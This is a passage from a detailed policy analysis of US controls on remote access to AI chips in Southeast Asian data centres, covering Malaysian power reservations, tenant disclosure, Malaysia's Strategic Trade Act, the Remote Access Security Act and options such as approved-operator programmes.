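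45,000 kilowatts × RM8.50 × 12 months = RM4.59 million a year

At four ringgit to the dollar, the penalty is about $1.1 million. DayOne's figures imply revenue of at least $1.5 million a year for each megawatt in use, so the same 45 megawatts could earn $67 million or more a year once leased. Because the penalty is less than 2 per cent of that, an operator with a reasonable chance of signing a large customer within a few years would willingly pay it.

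An operator that waits has to finance the land and the substation as well as pay the penalty. *Data centre demand to energise TNB growth* cites RHB Research as saying that all the supply agreements are "take-or-pay" for the first five years. TNB (2025) describes a further penalty, the Connected Load Charge, which applies for six years when a new customer's recorded demand falls below a reference level. The public still bears some of the risk. Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia’s power system* reports a warning that short commitments from some operators could make it harder to recover the cost of new power plants and grid connections.

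The claim that half the reserved power was for Chinese clients is much less certain because it comes from one anonymous person. Teoh reports a similar industry estimate, that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, but it covers existing capacity and includes ordinary cloud services. An operator can also reserve power for a type of customer before it has a contract with any such customer. TNB would then have a signed electricity agreement with the operator, but the operator would have no tenant to disclose.

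Reservations explain why published figures for the sector differ so widely. The lowest figure below comes from The Star's *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (2026). Bernama divides the 8.3 gigawatts of supply agreements into 4.5 gigawatts for 36 operating data centres and 3.8 gigawatts for 23 under construction. The approved total comes from The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026). Mustaffa reports the highest figure, which the trade minister gave on 4 November.

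| Measure | Gigawatts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Load in use | 1.05 | March 2026 |
| Maximum demand of 36 operating data centres | 4.5 | March 2026 |
| Supply agreements for 59 projects | 8.3 | First half of 2026 |
| Supply approved for data centres | 12.3 | August 2026 |
| Combined maximum demand of 117 data centres | 23.5 | November 2026 |

The minister's last figure probably adds up the full planned size of every project, including phases that have no approved supply. It cannot be electricity in use, because The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026) puts the whole country's demand at 22.5 gigawatts in 2027, with data centres accounting for 11 per cent of power use. The government expects data centres to reach a maximum demand of only 8.39 gigawatts by 2030.

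### One megawatt among 23,500

A cluster at the US threshold needs very little of this power. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and network equipment brings the figure to roughly the 1.4 kilowatts assumed earlier. The 758 H100s that just fit under the threshold therefore draw:

758 × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 1,060 kilowatts, or 1.06 megawatts

As a share of the 117 data centres' combined maximum demand, that is:

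1.06 ÷ 23,500 ≈ 0.0045 per cent, or about one part in 22,000

That comparison understates the cluster's relative size, because most of the 23,500 megawatts is not in use. The cluster is about 0.1 per cent of the 1,050-megawatt load in March 2026. That load works out to an average of 29 megawatts per site across 36 operating sites, and the cluster would be 3.6 per cent of that average.

An engineer could notice a change of that size at a single site but could not tell what caused it. If cooling and other overheads at a typical site use 30 per cent as much power as computing, they take nearly 7 megawatts. A 16 per cent rise in that overhead power, perhaps in hot weather, would look the same on the meter as a new cluster at the threshold, as would adding about 2,000 ordinary servers at 500 watts each. A meter at the site's main intake also records the power used by all halls and tenants together.

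Newer chips are even harder to find by their electricity use. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so the 300 chips that reach the threshold draw about half a megawatt. As chips do more computing per watt, reaching a fixed limit on computing power takes less and less electricity.

Power data are more useful for finding the largest clusters. ByteDance's planned 36,000 Blackwell chips would fill 500 racks and draw about 60 megawatts before cooling. No operator could add that much load without a large supply agreement, so a government looking for sites where someone might train a leading model could start with TNB's list of big customers. It would still have to find out what was in the racks and who was using them, because a Microsoft data center could draw the same amount of power.

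### Singapore and Australia

Singapore makes developers compete for approval to build new data centres. It stopped approving them in 2019, relaxed the ban in 2022 and awarded 80 megawatts of capacity in 2023, according to JD Supra's *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call*. A second round offers at least 200 megawatts. The government said it would judge applications on their strategic value to the digital economy, broader economic contribution and sustainability, as Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres* reports.

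Singapore's technical conditions are demanding. Withers' *Singapore's second data centre call for application* explains that a site may use no more than 1.25 units of electricity in total for each unit its computers use, and must earn the highest level of the national green certification. Proposals should also include measures operators will take with their users to make better use of the equipment. Singapore is therefore willing to set conditions that involve an operator's customers, though the purpose here is to save energy.

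Singapore had so little data-centre capacity to allocate that it could ask applicants almost anything about their users. That leverage did not make the selection an export check, because Singapore was choosing projects that would benefit its economy. The 2023 winners were Microsoft, the US data-centre company Equinix, GDS of Shanghai, and a consortium of the operator AirTrunk and ByteDance. The government knew that ByteDance was involved and evidently did not object, since a large Chinese technology company can benefit the economy as well as an American one.

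An Australian proposal is a closer model for a continuing duty. In July 2026 the Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the rules for the country's energy markets, recommended that data centres register with the electricity market operator (AEMC 2026). Registration would give the operator a better view of their demand and provide a "regulatory hook" for requiring them to contract for backup supply. Although its aims are entirely about energy, the proposal shows that a grid body can keep obligations on a data centre after connecting it, which a one-off planning permission does not do well.

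### Tenant disclosure as a condition

A host government could require every data centre to name its tenants as a condition of its permit or grid connection. A realistic condition would require the operator to name each tenant above a set size, identify the tenant's ultimate parent company as far as the operator knows, and report changes.

The register need not be large. With a cut-off of one megawatt, a 10-megawatt hall could have at most ten entries. Malaysia's entire data-centre load in March 2026 would produce at most about 1,050 entries, and probably far fewer, because the big tenants take tens of megawatts each. A much lower cut-off would include more small clusters but also many banks, hospitals and web companies.

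Tying the duty to the planning guideline would miss some AI clusters, because the guideline covers only developments above one MVA. Three hundred Blackwell chips and their cooling need about 0.65 megawatts, so a small data centre in an existing building could hold a cluster at the US threshold and still fall outside the scheme. Covering such clusters would require a lower cut-off, or one based on AI servers as well as power.

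A register would mainly help investigators know where to go. In the Megaspeed case, it would have listed Speedmatrix as a tenant at YTL's site and any other site where it had space. When the United States blacklisted the company, Malaysian officials could have seen at once which operators were hosting it. They would also have noticed when it left a site and known to ask where its servers had gone.

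A register would not have revealed Alibaba, which, according to published accounts, had no lease with YTL. To identify such customers, the government would have to require tenants to name their large customers, and those customers to name theirs. This would be a know-your-customer rule for compute providers, which would fit awkwardly in a building permit.

Client disclosure also fits poorly with the timing of a permit, because the operator applies before construction, when it may have only one client or none. In the invented hall, the lease ran for twelve years but the reseller's contract for only two, so a client list filed with the planning application would go out of date while the building was still in use. Disclosure would work better as a condition of a licence that the operator has to renew. Choy reports that Malaysia planned a single licensing authority for data centres in November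 2025, which would be well suited to administering that condition.

Someone would also have to check the answers. TNB could confirm that a site's total load roughly matched its tenants' declared capacity. MIDA or the trade ministry could compare the register with offtake agreements. The ministry already makes verification visits to data centres, according to Teoh. None of these checks would confirm a tenant's ultimate parent. The cheapest way to do that would probably be for operators to pay for an independent check on their largest tenants.

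The strongest objection is that checking tenants may fall outside these authorities' legal mandate. A council decides whether a building suits its site, and a water company decides whether it can supply enough water. In common-law countries such as Malaysia, courts can overturn a decision based on considerations outside the statute's purpose, so a council that refused permission because a tenant's parent company was in Shanghai would struggle to defend its decision in court. Parliament could widen the mandate or give the power to a federal licensing body instead. A federal body looks better, because dozens of councils would otherwise each have to interpret a US rule whose meaning American lawyers still dispute.

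Johor's committee has people who can judge a drainage report or a substation, but working out whether linked data halls exceed 12 million TPP takes different expertise. Officials could instead collect only company names, parent companies and megawatts, and leave a specialist body to decide which cases deserve attention.

Keeping customer information confidential is difficult. Operators treat their customers' identities as a trade secret, and DayOne did not name its largest customer even in its prospectus. Johor's committee includes utilities with commercial interests and agencies whose job is to attract investment. A list of every tenant's size and location would also interest thieves and foreign intelligence services. Under the present checklist, client lists go only to MDEC. That is a sensible start, but a compulsory register would need rules on who may see it, how long officials keep it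 and when they may share it with another government.

The agencies' own incentives may matter more than any of these. MIDA and MDEC exist partly to bring data centres to Malaysia, and data centres and cloud computing made up more than a third of the investment MIDA approved in the first nine months of 2026. An agency that reports its success by the value of investment may be reluctant to find problems with a large tenant. Putting the register under a body with no investment target would help.

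Cutting off power is the government's strongest threat, but it would also harm tenants who did nothing wrong. TNB can disconnect a whole site, while the tenant that gave a false answer may use only one of its thirty megawatts. A hospital with servers there would lose power along with the restricted customer. Operators would know that a government would rarely do this. A fine, or a refusal to approve the next phase of construction, would be easier to use and therefore a more believable threat.

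## What host governments can enforce under their own law

Suppose a Malaysian provider begins renting 2,000 H100s to a Shanghai company in December 2026 without a US licence. BIS would treat the rental as a violation of the EAR. That alone would not allow a Malaysian customs or police officer to enter the data hall, seize the servers or order the provider to stop. Officers get their powers from Malaysian statutes, and breaking a US regulation is not in itself an offence in Malaysia.

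American investigators have no such powers there either. When BIS agents inspected Megaspeed in Singapore, they went with local officers. The US government can still refuse the provider new chips, put it on the Entity List or bring criminal charges against the people who run it. Charges have a limited effect on people who stay out of the United States, because extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. A host government's power to act by itself depends on what its trade law covers.

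### Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act

Malaysia's main law on sensitive trade is the Strategic Trade Act 2010. According to the official *FAQ* of the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI), it controls the export, transhipment, transit and brokering of strategic items, along with activities that help build weapons of mass destruction. The *Strategic Trade Bill 2010*, as presented to parliament, defines exporting as taking an item out of Malaysia by land, sea or air, or transmitting technology abroad. Transhipment and transit cover goods that enter Malaysia on their way to another country. MITI (2015) said the Act targets exporters, traders, manufacturers, brokers and others who own a product when it is exported.

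A compute provider that keeps its servers in Johor is none of these.

| What happens to an H100 server | Position under Malaysian trade-control law |
|---|---|
| It arrives in Johor and stays there | No import licence needed |
| It leaves Johor for China | Permit required since July 2025 |
| It passes through a Malaysian port on its way to China | Permit required since July 2025 |
| Its owner sells it to a Chinese-owned company in Johor | No export, so no permit |
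| A Shanghai company logs in to it | No export of the server, so no permit |

The United States requires a licence for that sale in Johor because it is an in-country transfer. The bill's permit provisions contain no equivalent requirement, so a Malaysian official who learned of the sale would have nothing to enforce.

The Act restricts a few uses. The bill makes it an offence to give technical assistance intended for a "restricted activity", which means work that supports nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems. Technical assistance includes instructions, training and consulting. Prosecutors could probably charge a Johor provider whose engineers knowingly helped a customer design a missile for nuclear warheads. The offence is close to the American limits on what US persons may do, and it does not cover commercial AI, conventional weapons or most intelligence work.

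Trained models are harder to classify. Under the bill, technology includes software, and sending technology abroad counts as an export. If a Shanghai company trained a model in Johor and downloaded it, an official could argue that somebody had exported software. But the permit requirement covers technology that the minister has listed or that the sender has reason to connect with a weapons programme, and an ordinary language model is unlikely to meet either condition.

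The minister can also name "prohibited end-users", to whom nobody may export, tranship or bring in transit any strategic or unlisted item. If the minister named a company in Shanghai, a trader could no longer ship servers to it through Malaysia, but a provider in Johor could still let it use servers there remotely.

### The July 2025 permit

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a strategic trade permit for all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin (MITI, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*, 2025). The ministry aimed to close regulatory gaps while Malaysia considered adding the chips to its list of strategic items.

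MITI's announcement goes further than its legal basis, section 12 of the Act, which is a "catch-all" provision for unlisted items. According to the ministry, section 12 requires a company to notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving an unlisted item if it knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the item will be misused or used for a restricted activity. A trader sending H100 servers to a hospital in Vietnam would have no such suspicion. The trader would still be wise to apply for a permit, but a prosecutor who brought charges for not applying would have to identify which requirement of section 12 had been breached. A prosecution for smuggling servers to a Chinese internet company would face a similar difficulty, because selling advertisements and training chatbots are not restricted activities. The case would have to rest on the word "misused", which MITI did not define.

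Listing the chips would solve this, because the bill requires a permit to export a listed item whatever the exporter knows or suspects. The bill as introduced set a minimum of ten years in prison or a fine of RM10 million for individuals who knowingly exported listed goods other than arms without a permit, though parliament has since amended the penalties. Malaysia had apparently not listed the chips a year after the announcement. WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), a notification from July, describes the measure as licensing for the export of "unlisted strategic goods".

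The phrase "of US origin" is also ambiguous. Most of Nvidia's advanced chips are made in Taiwan and fall under US law only through the foreign direct product rule. MITI presumably meant chips designed by American companies, but a defendant could argue that a chip made in Taiwan and mounted in a server in Mexico is not of US origin.

Malaysia also presents the permit as its own policy rather than as help with an American one. In the WTO notification, it relies on the security exceptions in world trade law, the exception for protecting life and health, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. These are reasonable grounds for requiring a permit to move chips, but it would be a stretch to use them to tell a Johor landlord which e-commerce companies may use a server.

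### Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act has a similar structure. It covers the export, transhipment, transit and brokering of controlled goods and the electronic transfer of controlled technology, with a catch-all for weapons of mass destruction. The Singapore government has said it is not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but will not let companies use their links with Singapore to get around them.

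Singapore's best-known prosecution over AI servers relies on fraud law rather than trade-control law. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment, an offence that carries up to 20 years in prison. The authorities' inquiry into Megaspeed also concerns possible false declarations.

Fraud law can cover how computing hardware is used as well as where it is moved. In May 2025 BIS advised sellers to obtain written statements about a provider's customers. If a buyer in Singapore signs such a statement knowing it is false, prosecutors there may have a case under local law without having to prove a breach of the EAR. Fraud law does not cover a provider that openly tells its supplier it will serve Alibaba, because it deceives nobody. A provider that answers honestly and signs a Chinese customer a year later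 has probably broken a contract at most, which the supplier can sue over but the police cannot enforce.

Singapore's investigators have difficulty obtaining evidence held abroad. The false statement may be in a supplier's files in California while the servers are in Malaysia, so the investigators need help from two other governments. They have complained that American assistance is limited, which would make the evidence harder to obtain.

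Thailand's 2019 law on trade connected with weapons of mass destruction, like the Malaysian and Singaporean statutes, covers transfers of sensitive goods and technology between parties or across borders. Indonesia has relied on general customs and trade law and on separate rules for nuclear and chemical materials, rather than on a single strategic trade act like Malaysia's. Indonesian officials would therefore probably have even less legal basis than Malaysian officials for stopping a rental such as INF Tech's if BIS asked them to.

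### What Malaysia has done since the rule

Malaysia's first public statements were about whether chips had left the country. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" or formal foreign request. Three days later, Teoh reports, his ministry denied having cleared the company and said it was checking with customs whether any imported chips had been re-exported. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that customs and enforcement agencies would assist with the review. These responses fit the powers in the Strategic Trade Act.

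Remote access was more difficult. On 18 November, the government told the industry to follow the American rule, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), Johari was still asking Washington about the licensing requirements and about data-centre services to third parties, which section 744.24 covers. He said he would inform all 117 approved projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements, although BIS had already published them. On 1 December, Malaysia still wanted further clarification before implementing controls, according to Ariffin's *US chip curbs* (2026).

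"Must comply" here seems to be advice about consequences. MITI had similarly said in July 2025 that it expected companies to comply with the international obligations that applied to them to avoid "secondary sanctions", which are penalties that one country puts on foreign companies for their dealings with others. MITI did not cite a Malaysian penalty for serving a Chinese customer, and there does not appear to be one.

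Malaysia's government took its strongest step after the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies. On 24 November MITI said that MIDA, the investment agency, would notify operators that they should not accept any of the seven as tenants or customers. Tan Ai Leng describes this as advice, while The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) says that Malaysia "ordered" operators to comply. Advice is the safer reading, since neither account cites a law under which MIDA could punish an operator for housing a tenant. Even so, an operator that needs MIDA's approval for its next building would hesitate to ignore the notice.

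The notice goes beyond the American measure in one respect. The Entity List restricts the supply of goods, software and technology to a listed company. Floor space, electricity and cooling are outside those categories, so Malaysia is asking its operators to withhold services that the listing does not plainly forbid. This is easy to ask because there are only seven names and they are public. The notice does not help an operator decide how to treat other tenants with Chinese customers.

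The US list also contains an error, or at least a confusing entry. BIS put three of the companies under Malaysia, but MITI replied that only Speedmatrix and MSFusion were Malaysian, and that MIDA had no record of PT Megaspeed International as an operator or tenant. Tan Ai Leng identifies PT Megaspeed International as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. The US listing applies to the company wherever it is, but a Malaysian notice can do little about a business in Indonesia, and no comparable Indonesian notice has been reported.

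### Who imported the chips

On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. He asked how Washington could expect enforcement "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that the authorities were struggling with the new rules because they lacked proper records. The News International adds that the government would use the list of names to track shipments in a public registry and check that nobody was quietly sending the chips onward.

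The request is partly a result of Malaysia's choice not to require a licence to import AI chips, which means no agency keeps a file of applicants. Importers still make customs declarations, and Bloomberg used Malaysian customs data to count Megaspeed's chips. So the government has at least some of the importers' names, but it would have to separate AI servers from other computers, and a declaration may describe the goods only in general terms. With the right product names, a customs service could probably produce a useful partial list in a few weeks.

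BIS may not have a complete list either. Until November 2026 most sales to Malaysia needed no licence, so BIS received no applications for them, and servers shipped straight from an Asian factory to Johor did not pass through American customs. When the Commerce Department investigated Megaspeed, it had to ask Nvidia for sales records. Nvidia sells many chips to companies that build them into servers for resale, so the final buyer's name may be in the files of a server maker such as Aivres.

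New imports should be easier to trace. BIS will receive licence applications for most buyers in Malaysia and monthly reports on shipments to American-owned buyers. It could share that information with Malaysia if US confidentiality rules allow, and Malaysia could promise to use it only for enforcement. The proposed public registry would make this arrangement harder, because chip buyers do not want competitors or thieves to know what chips they have and where.

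Even a perfect list would only help Malaysia check whether the chips are still in the country, which is all the Strategic Trade Act lets it check. In the hypothetical Johor hall, the importer is the Malaysian company that owns the chips. The Shanghai group that uses 2,000 of them is separated from that company by three contracts and would not appear on the list. Malaysian officials could find every server in its rack and report no re-export, while BIS regarded the same hall as a serious violation.

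### Stalled financing and the money at stake

Data centres have quickly become a large part of Malaysia's approved investment. Teoh puts approved data-centre investment at RM1.25 billion in 2021, or 0.4 per cent of all approvals, and RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026, or 43.9 per cent. For the first nine months of 2026, Mustaffa reports RM123.5 billion (about $31 billion at four ringgit to the dollar) for data centres and cloud computing, or 35.2 per cent, across 86 projects.

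If the two 2026 figures cover the same kinds of project, approvals in the third quarter were:

RM123.5 billion − RM95.8 billion = RM27.7 billion

Approved investment averaged RM47.9 billion a quarter over the first two quarters. Approvals had thus slowed before the American rule appeared, though a few very large projects can distort any one quarter. Approved investment is also only what companies intend to spend, and much of it has not been spent. According to a caption in The Business Times, 55 of the 117 approved data centres were operating in November, so more than half had yet to open.

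Unfinished projects are the most exposed. Banking executives told Teoh that about half of financing deals for coming Malaysian projects had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months until the US government clarified its position. They said this on or before 13 November, several days before the rule took effect, so the initial disruption came from the Megaspeed affair and the expectation of new controls. One investment banker said that without imported processors "you can't even offer any compute", and that no lender would touch a company under US investigation. YTL Power, which runs the Johor site where Speedmatrix was a tenant, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in the same week.

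These figures come from unnamed bankers and a few days of share trading, and they may look exaggerated in a year, but the mechanism behind them is convincing. A bank in Kuala Lumpur can refuse a loan without a Malaysian statute. If it fears that BIS will cut off a borrower's chips, it will demand the checks that no Malaysian official has the power to order. A provider that has already finished its data hall and paid for its cluster faces much less of this pressure.

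Dependence on Chinese tenants varies a good deal between sites. Mustaffa's sources expect uneven effects because Malaysian data centres also run cloud services for social media and online shopping. The worst placed are probably halls designed for AI that have one Chinese customer and still need loans. Their owners could look for American tenants, who can import chips without waiting for the five-country licence, but those tenants could bargain hard, knowing how badly the owners needed them.

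Malaysia has reasons not to offend the United States or China. MIDA's figures for the nine months show the United States as the largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with about RM38 billion each. Some of the Singaporean investment may serve Chinese customers, as DayOne's does.

### Sovereignty and neutrality

In The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia could accept a condition that chips made in the country by American companies go only to the United States. He said it would not agree to anything that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He said he had told President Trump this in Manila, and had also told the US secretary of state and the trade representative.

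The position is clear enough, but it addresses a somewhat different issue from the one BIS has raised. Section 744.24 concerns imported chips in data centres and who uses them. It does not forbid Chinese investment in Malaysia or specify where chips made there must go. Anwar seems to have been describing conditions in wider trade talks. Malaysian politicians have some reason to treat the subjects as one, because chipmaking matters more to voters. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026), published on 6 December, reports that he sent two ministers to ask chip manufacturers about the effects and said that tens of thousands of workers could be affected. Nobody has made a comparable claim about data centre jobs.

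His second argument is neutrality. The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties* (2026) reports him as saying Malaysia leaned towards neither power, though he generally found Beijing easier to deal with. He also said Malaysia would seek payment from foreign investors who wanted help protecting their supply chains: "You pay." This is a fair point about enforcement too, because if Malaysia inspected data centres to uphold an American rule, its taxpayers would fund a policy that drives away some of the country's investment.

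The objection to American jurisdiction is strongest for chips already in the country. A Malaysian company that lawfully bought H100s in 2024 owns them, keeps them in Malaysia and breaks no Malaysian law by renting them out, but in November 2026 a foreign agency attached a new condition to those chips. The objection is weaker for chips not yet shipped, since a seller's government can set terms before the sale and the buyer can decline them. Malaysia is also badly placed to object to extraterritorial law in principle, because its own Strategic Trade Bill applied to any person of any nationality, inside or outside Malaysia.

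Uneven treatment is perhaps the host governments' better complaint. A Malaysian-owned provider needs a US licence to buy servers for a Malaysian hospital, while an American-owned competitor nearby does not. Japan, where Tencent rented a large cluster, is not on the list. BIS cites a higher risk of diversion in the five countries, but a government cannot easily fix the problem if it cannot see the evidence for its own country.

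Washington's broader reply is that advanced chips are American technology and it may decide what happens to them. It has backed this claim with the November rule, which threatens import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. Anwar has put Malaysia's exports to the United States at RM100 billion, and The News International puts semiconductor trade at RM233 billion, which may count imports too. Either figure is large enough that a government would hesitate to risk that trade to protect a rental contract.

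BIS has not explained what it means by tolerating evasion. It could reasonably blame a government for ignoring forged shipping papers, since smuggling chips out of Malaysia already goes against Malaysian policy, but it has less reason to blame one for failing to stop a rental that its own law allows. If BIS counts that as tolerance, its threat is in effect a demand for new legislation.

The Agreement on Reciprocal Trade that Malaysia signed with the United States in October 2025 contains commitments to cooperate on export controls and to bring Malaysian practice closer to American controls. The United States has also sought economic-security commitments from Thailand and Indonesia. Even if Malaysia and the United States both regard their agreement as binding, a treaty does not change Malaysian law until parliament passes a statute. American negotiators could cite the agreement in trade talks,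 but a Malaysian customs officer could not rely on it to seize a server.

Anwar hopes to get better terms through a common position in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). He has raised the matter with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and said he might do so with President Prabowo Subianto of Indonesia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand face the same licence requirement, so they share an interest in having it lifted. Vietnam and the Philippines are not on the American list and could attract some of the projects that their neighbours lose.

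## Further policy options and the case for and against them

The South-East Asian host governments want the United States to lift its new licence requirement, while many members of Congress want BIS to have more power over rentals. Their main proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate rentals directly, whereas the November rule regulates them through conditions attached to the chips.

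### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Tan reports that the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. The Senate sent the bill to its Banking Committee, which already had a narrower version from two Republican and two Democratic senators. In August, PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed the House bill as in committee.

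David Feith, a former US national-security official, told the committee in June that it had "a rare legislative opportunity" to pass a package of export-control bills (Feith (2026)). Its chairman, Tim Scott, opened a hearing on 3 December by complaining about "remote access workarounds" and Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Both versions lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the next Congress would have to start again.

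The *Remote Access Security Act*, as passed by the U.S. House, would add remote access to the activities that BIS may control, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS could then require licences for remote access and punish violations with civil and criminal penalties. The bill does not itself require licences, so BIS would first have to write a regulation and tell two congressional committees what risk it addressed and how it might affect the economy, though it would not need their approval. Tan points out that the power could be useful even if BIS never used it, because the United States could threaten to use it.

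The Act would help BIS most with rentals that began before the November rule, because an old contract may involve no new export or transfer. Under the Act, BIS could regulate the continuing service itself and fine the provider, instead of only threatening to restrict its future chip supplies. It could regulate large shared clouds in the same way.

The House text may lower the standard of proof too. It covers access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", while the November rule depends on what a supplier knows. BIS could perhaps pursue a provider that carelessly failed to identify its customer. But the quoted words describe the foreign customer's access, so it is unclear whose carelessness counts. The text leaves the standard for criminal liability unchanged.

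A new statute would not give American investigators the power to enter a data center in Johor. It would also depend on the chips being under US jurisdiction, so a provider that used only Chinese chips made without American technology could ignore it.

### Infrastructure, platforms and software

The Senate version, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), would give BIS much less power:

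| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the 2018 export-control statute | Only items on the Commerce Control List, such as advanced chips |
| Customers | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and companies with a parent there |
| Services | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure only |
| Customer's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States |
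| Risk that the Secretary of Commerce must find | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | After ten years |

The Senate text gives examples of serious risks, such as training a model that makes biological weapons much easier to obtain, or one that finds and exploits software flaws by itself. BIS could rely on other examples. But the words "has demonstrated" could cause trouble, because BIS would want to stop a dangerous training run before the model existed.

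Most of the argument over scope concerns which types of cloud service the controls should cover. The US standards institute NIST divides cloud services into three types. With an infrastructure service, the customer rents computing capacity and installs its own software. With a platform service, the provider manages the machines and supplies tools, so a customer can upload data and have the system train a model. With a software service, the customer uses a finished program, such as an AI model that answers questions.

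The Senate text covers only infrastructure. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that a company unable to rent servers could train the same model on a managed platform. It recommends covering platforms too, including any managed service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. This seems right, since the chips and the finished model could be the same either way. A platform provider can also comply more easily than a bare-metal provider, because it can usually see more of the customer's work.

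Adding software would, under the broad House definition, apparently let BIS control who may use American AI models over the internet. The Secretary of Commerce has already sent Anthropic, a US developer, a letter requiring a licence to export or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on existing controls on military-intelligence uses, and IAPS found it unclear whether these controls covered people who only sent questions to a model and received answers. Anthropic nonetheless shut off access to the models themselves, not just to their weights.

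BIS took the view in 2014 that using a program's functions over a network differs from receiving the program, which would favour a narrow reading of the letter. IAPS sees a possible benefit in covering software, because Congress could specify exactly what BIS may control and so give it less reason to stretch powers designed for something else. The House text instead leaves the limits almost entirely to the Secretary of Commerce. It also applies to customers of any foreign nationality, so it could cover a French hospital using an American model. Congress would probably do better to treat access to models in a separate provision, because a TPP threshold measures how much hardware someone can use and is almost no guide to the risk of letting them query a finished model.

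### Denial, approved operators and agreements

Four other approaches would change who gets access or who enforces the limits. Governments could combine several of them, and the November rule already contains parts of the first two in the table.

| Approach | What it controls | Who must comply | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-total denial | Almost all use by restricted companies | Every provider with US-controlled chips | Lost sales and checks on many small customers | Hidden customers, smuggling, a switch to Chinese chips |
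| Approved operators | Which companies may receive chips, and on what conditions | Operators that apply | Vetting, reports and security | Weak audits, or standards only large companies can meet |
| Host-government agreements | Chips and their use within one country | Companies under that country's law | New laws and inspectors, lost Chinese business | Reluctant enforcement, customers moving elsewhere |
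| Matching allied controls | The same transactions in several countries | Providers in each country | Lost contracts and long negotiations | Different definitions, or a large host that does not join |

BIS could come close to denial without new legislation by lowering its 12 million TPP threshold and refusing nearly all applications. It would then have to decide which customers to exclude. If it barred only Chinese companies, Tan notes, providers would have to identify customers who use shell companies and disguised network addresses. Barring every foreign customer would make identification easy but would cut off most of the cloud industry's foreign business, and nobody seriously proposes it.

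Trade bargaining makes a lasting ban less likely, because an administration that wants to trade licences for concessions has a reason to keep granting some. Tan reports that the Trump administration secured Chinese rare earths partly in exchange for suspending newly expanded export controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares such deal-making with strict enforcement and considers a path between them more likely.

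Under an approved-operator programme, a company proves once that it can be trusted with chips, and after that it doesn't need a licence for each shipment. BIS opened its Data Center Validated End User programme in October 2024. Applicants outside the arms-embargoed countries describe their owners, customers and security, and officials from several departments review the applications. Approved operators report regularly and accept on-site reviews. The AI Diffusion Rule developed the same idea in its trusted statuses.

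Such a programme would give BIS a relationship with the operator that continues after delivery, which an ordinary sale to Malaysia never did. It could also answer Malaysia's complaint about the exemption for American-owned buyers, which uses nationality as a rough proxy for good conduct. A Malaysian company that named its large customers and accepted audits might deserve the same treatment.

Microsoft could bear the burden more easily than a company with one 10-megawatt data hall. Approval can end for reasons an operator doesn't control. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the similar status of Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China, though both companies had held it for years. BIS would also have to check the reports, and Tan cites GAO assessments showing that controls on hardware alone had already strained the agency's resources.

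Agreements with host governments would provide the local legal powers that BIS lacks. The Gulf offers a partial model. In November 2025, after talks between governments, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Washington had leverage because those countries already needed licences, and it has had the same leverage over Malaysia since November 2026.

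Under an agreement with Malaysia, BIS could share importers' names in return for site inspections and a requirement that operators name their large users. Malaysia has about 55 operating data centres, so inspecting each twice a year would mean about 110 visits, which a small team could manage. Tracing the users through several resales would take more work, and Malaysia would need a statute to punish false answers.

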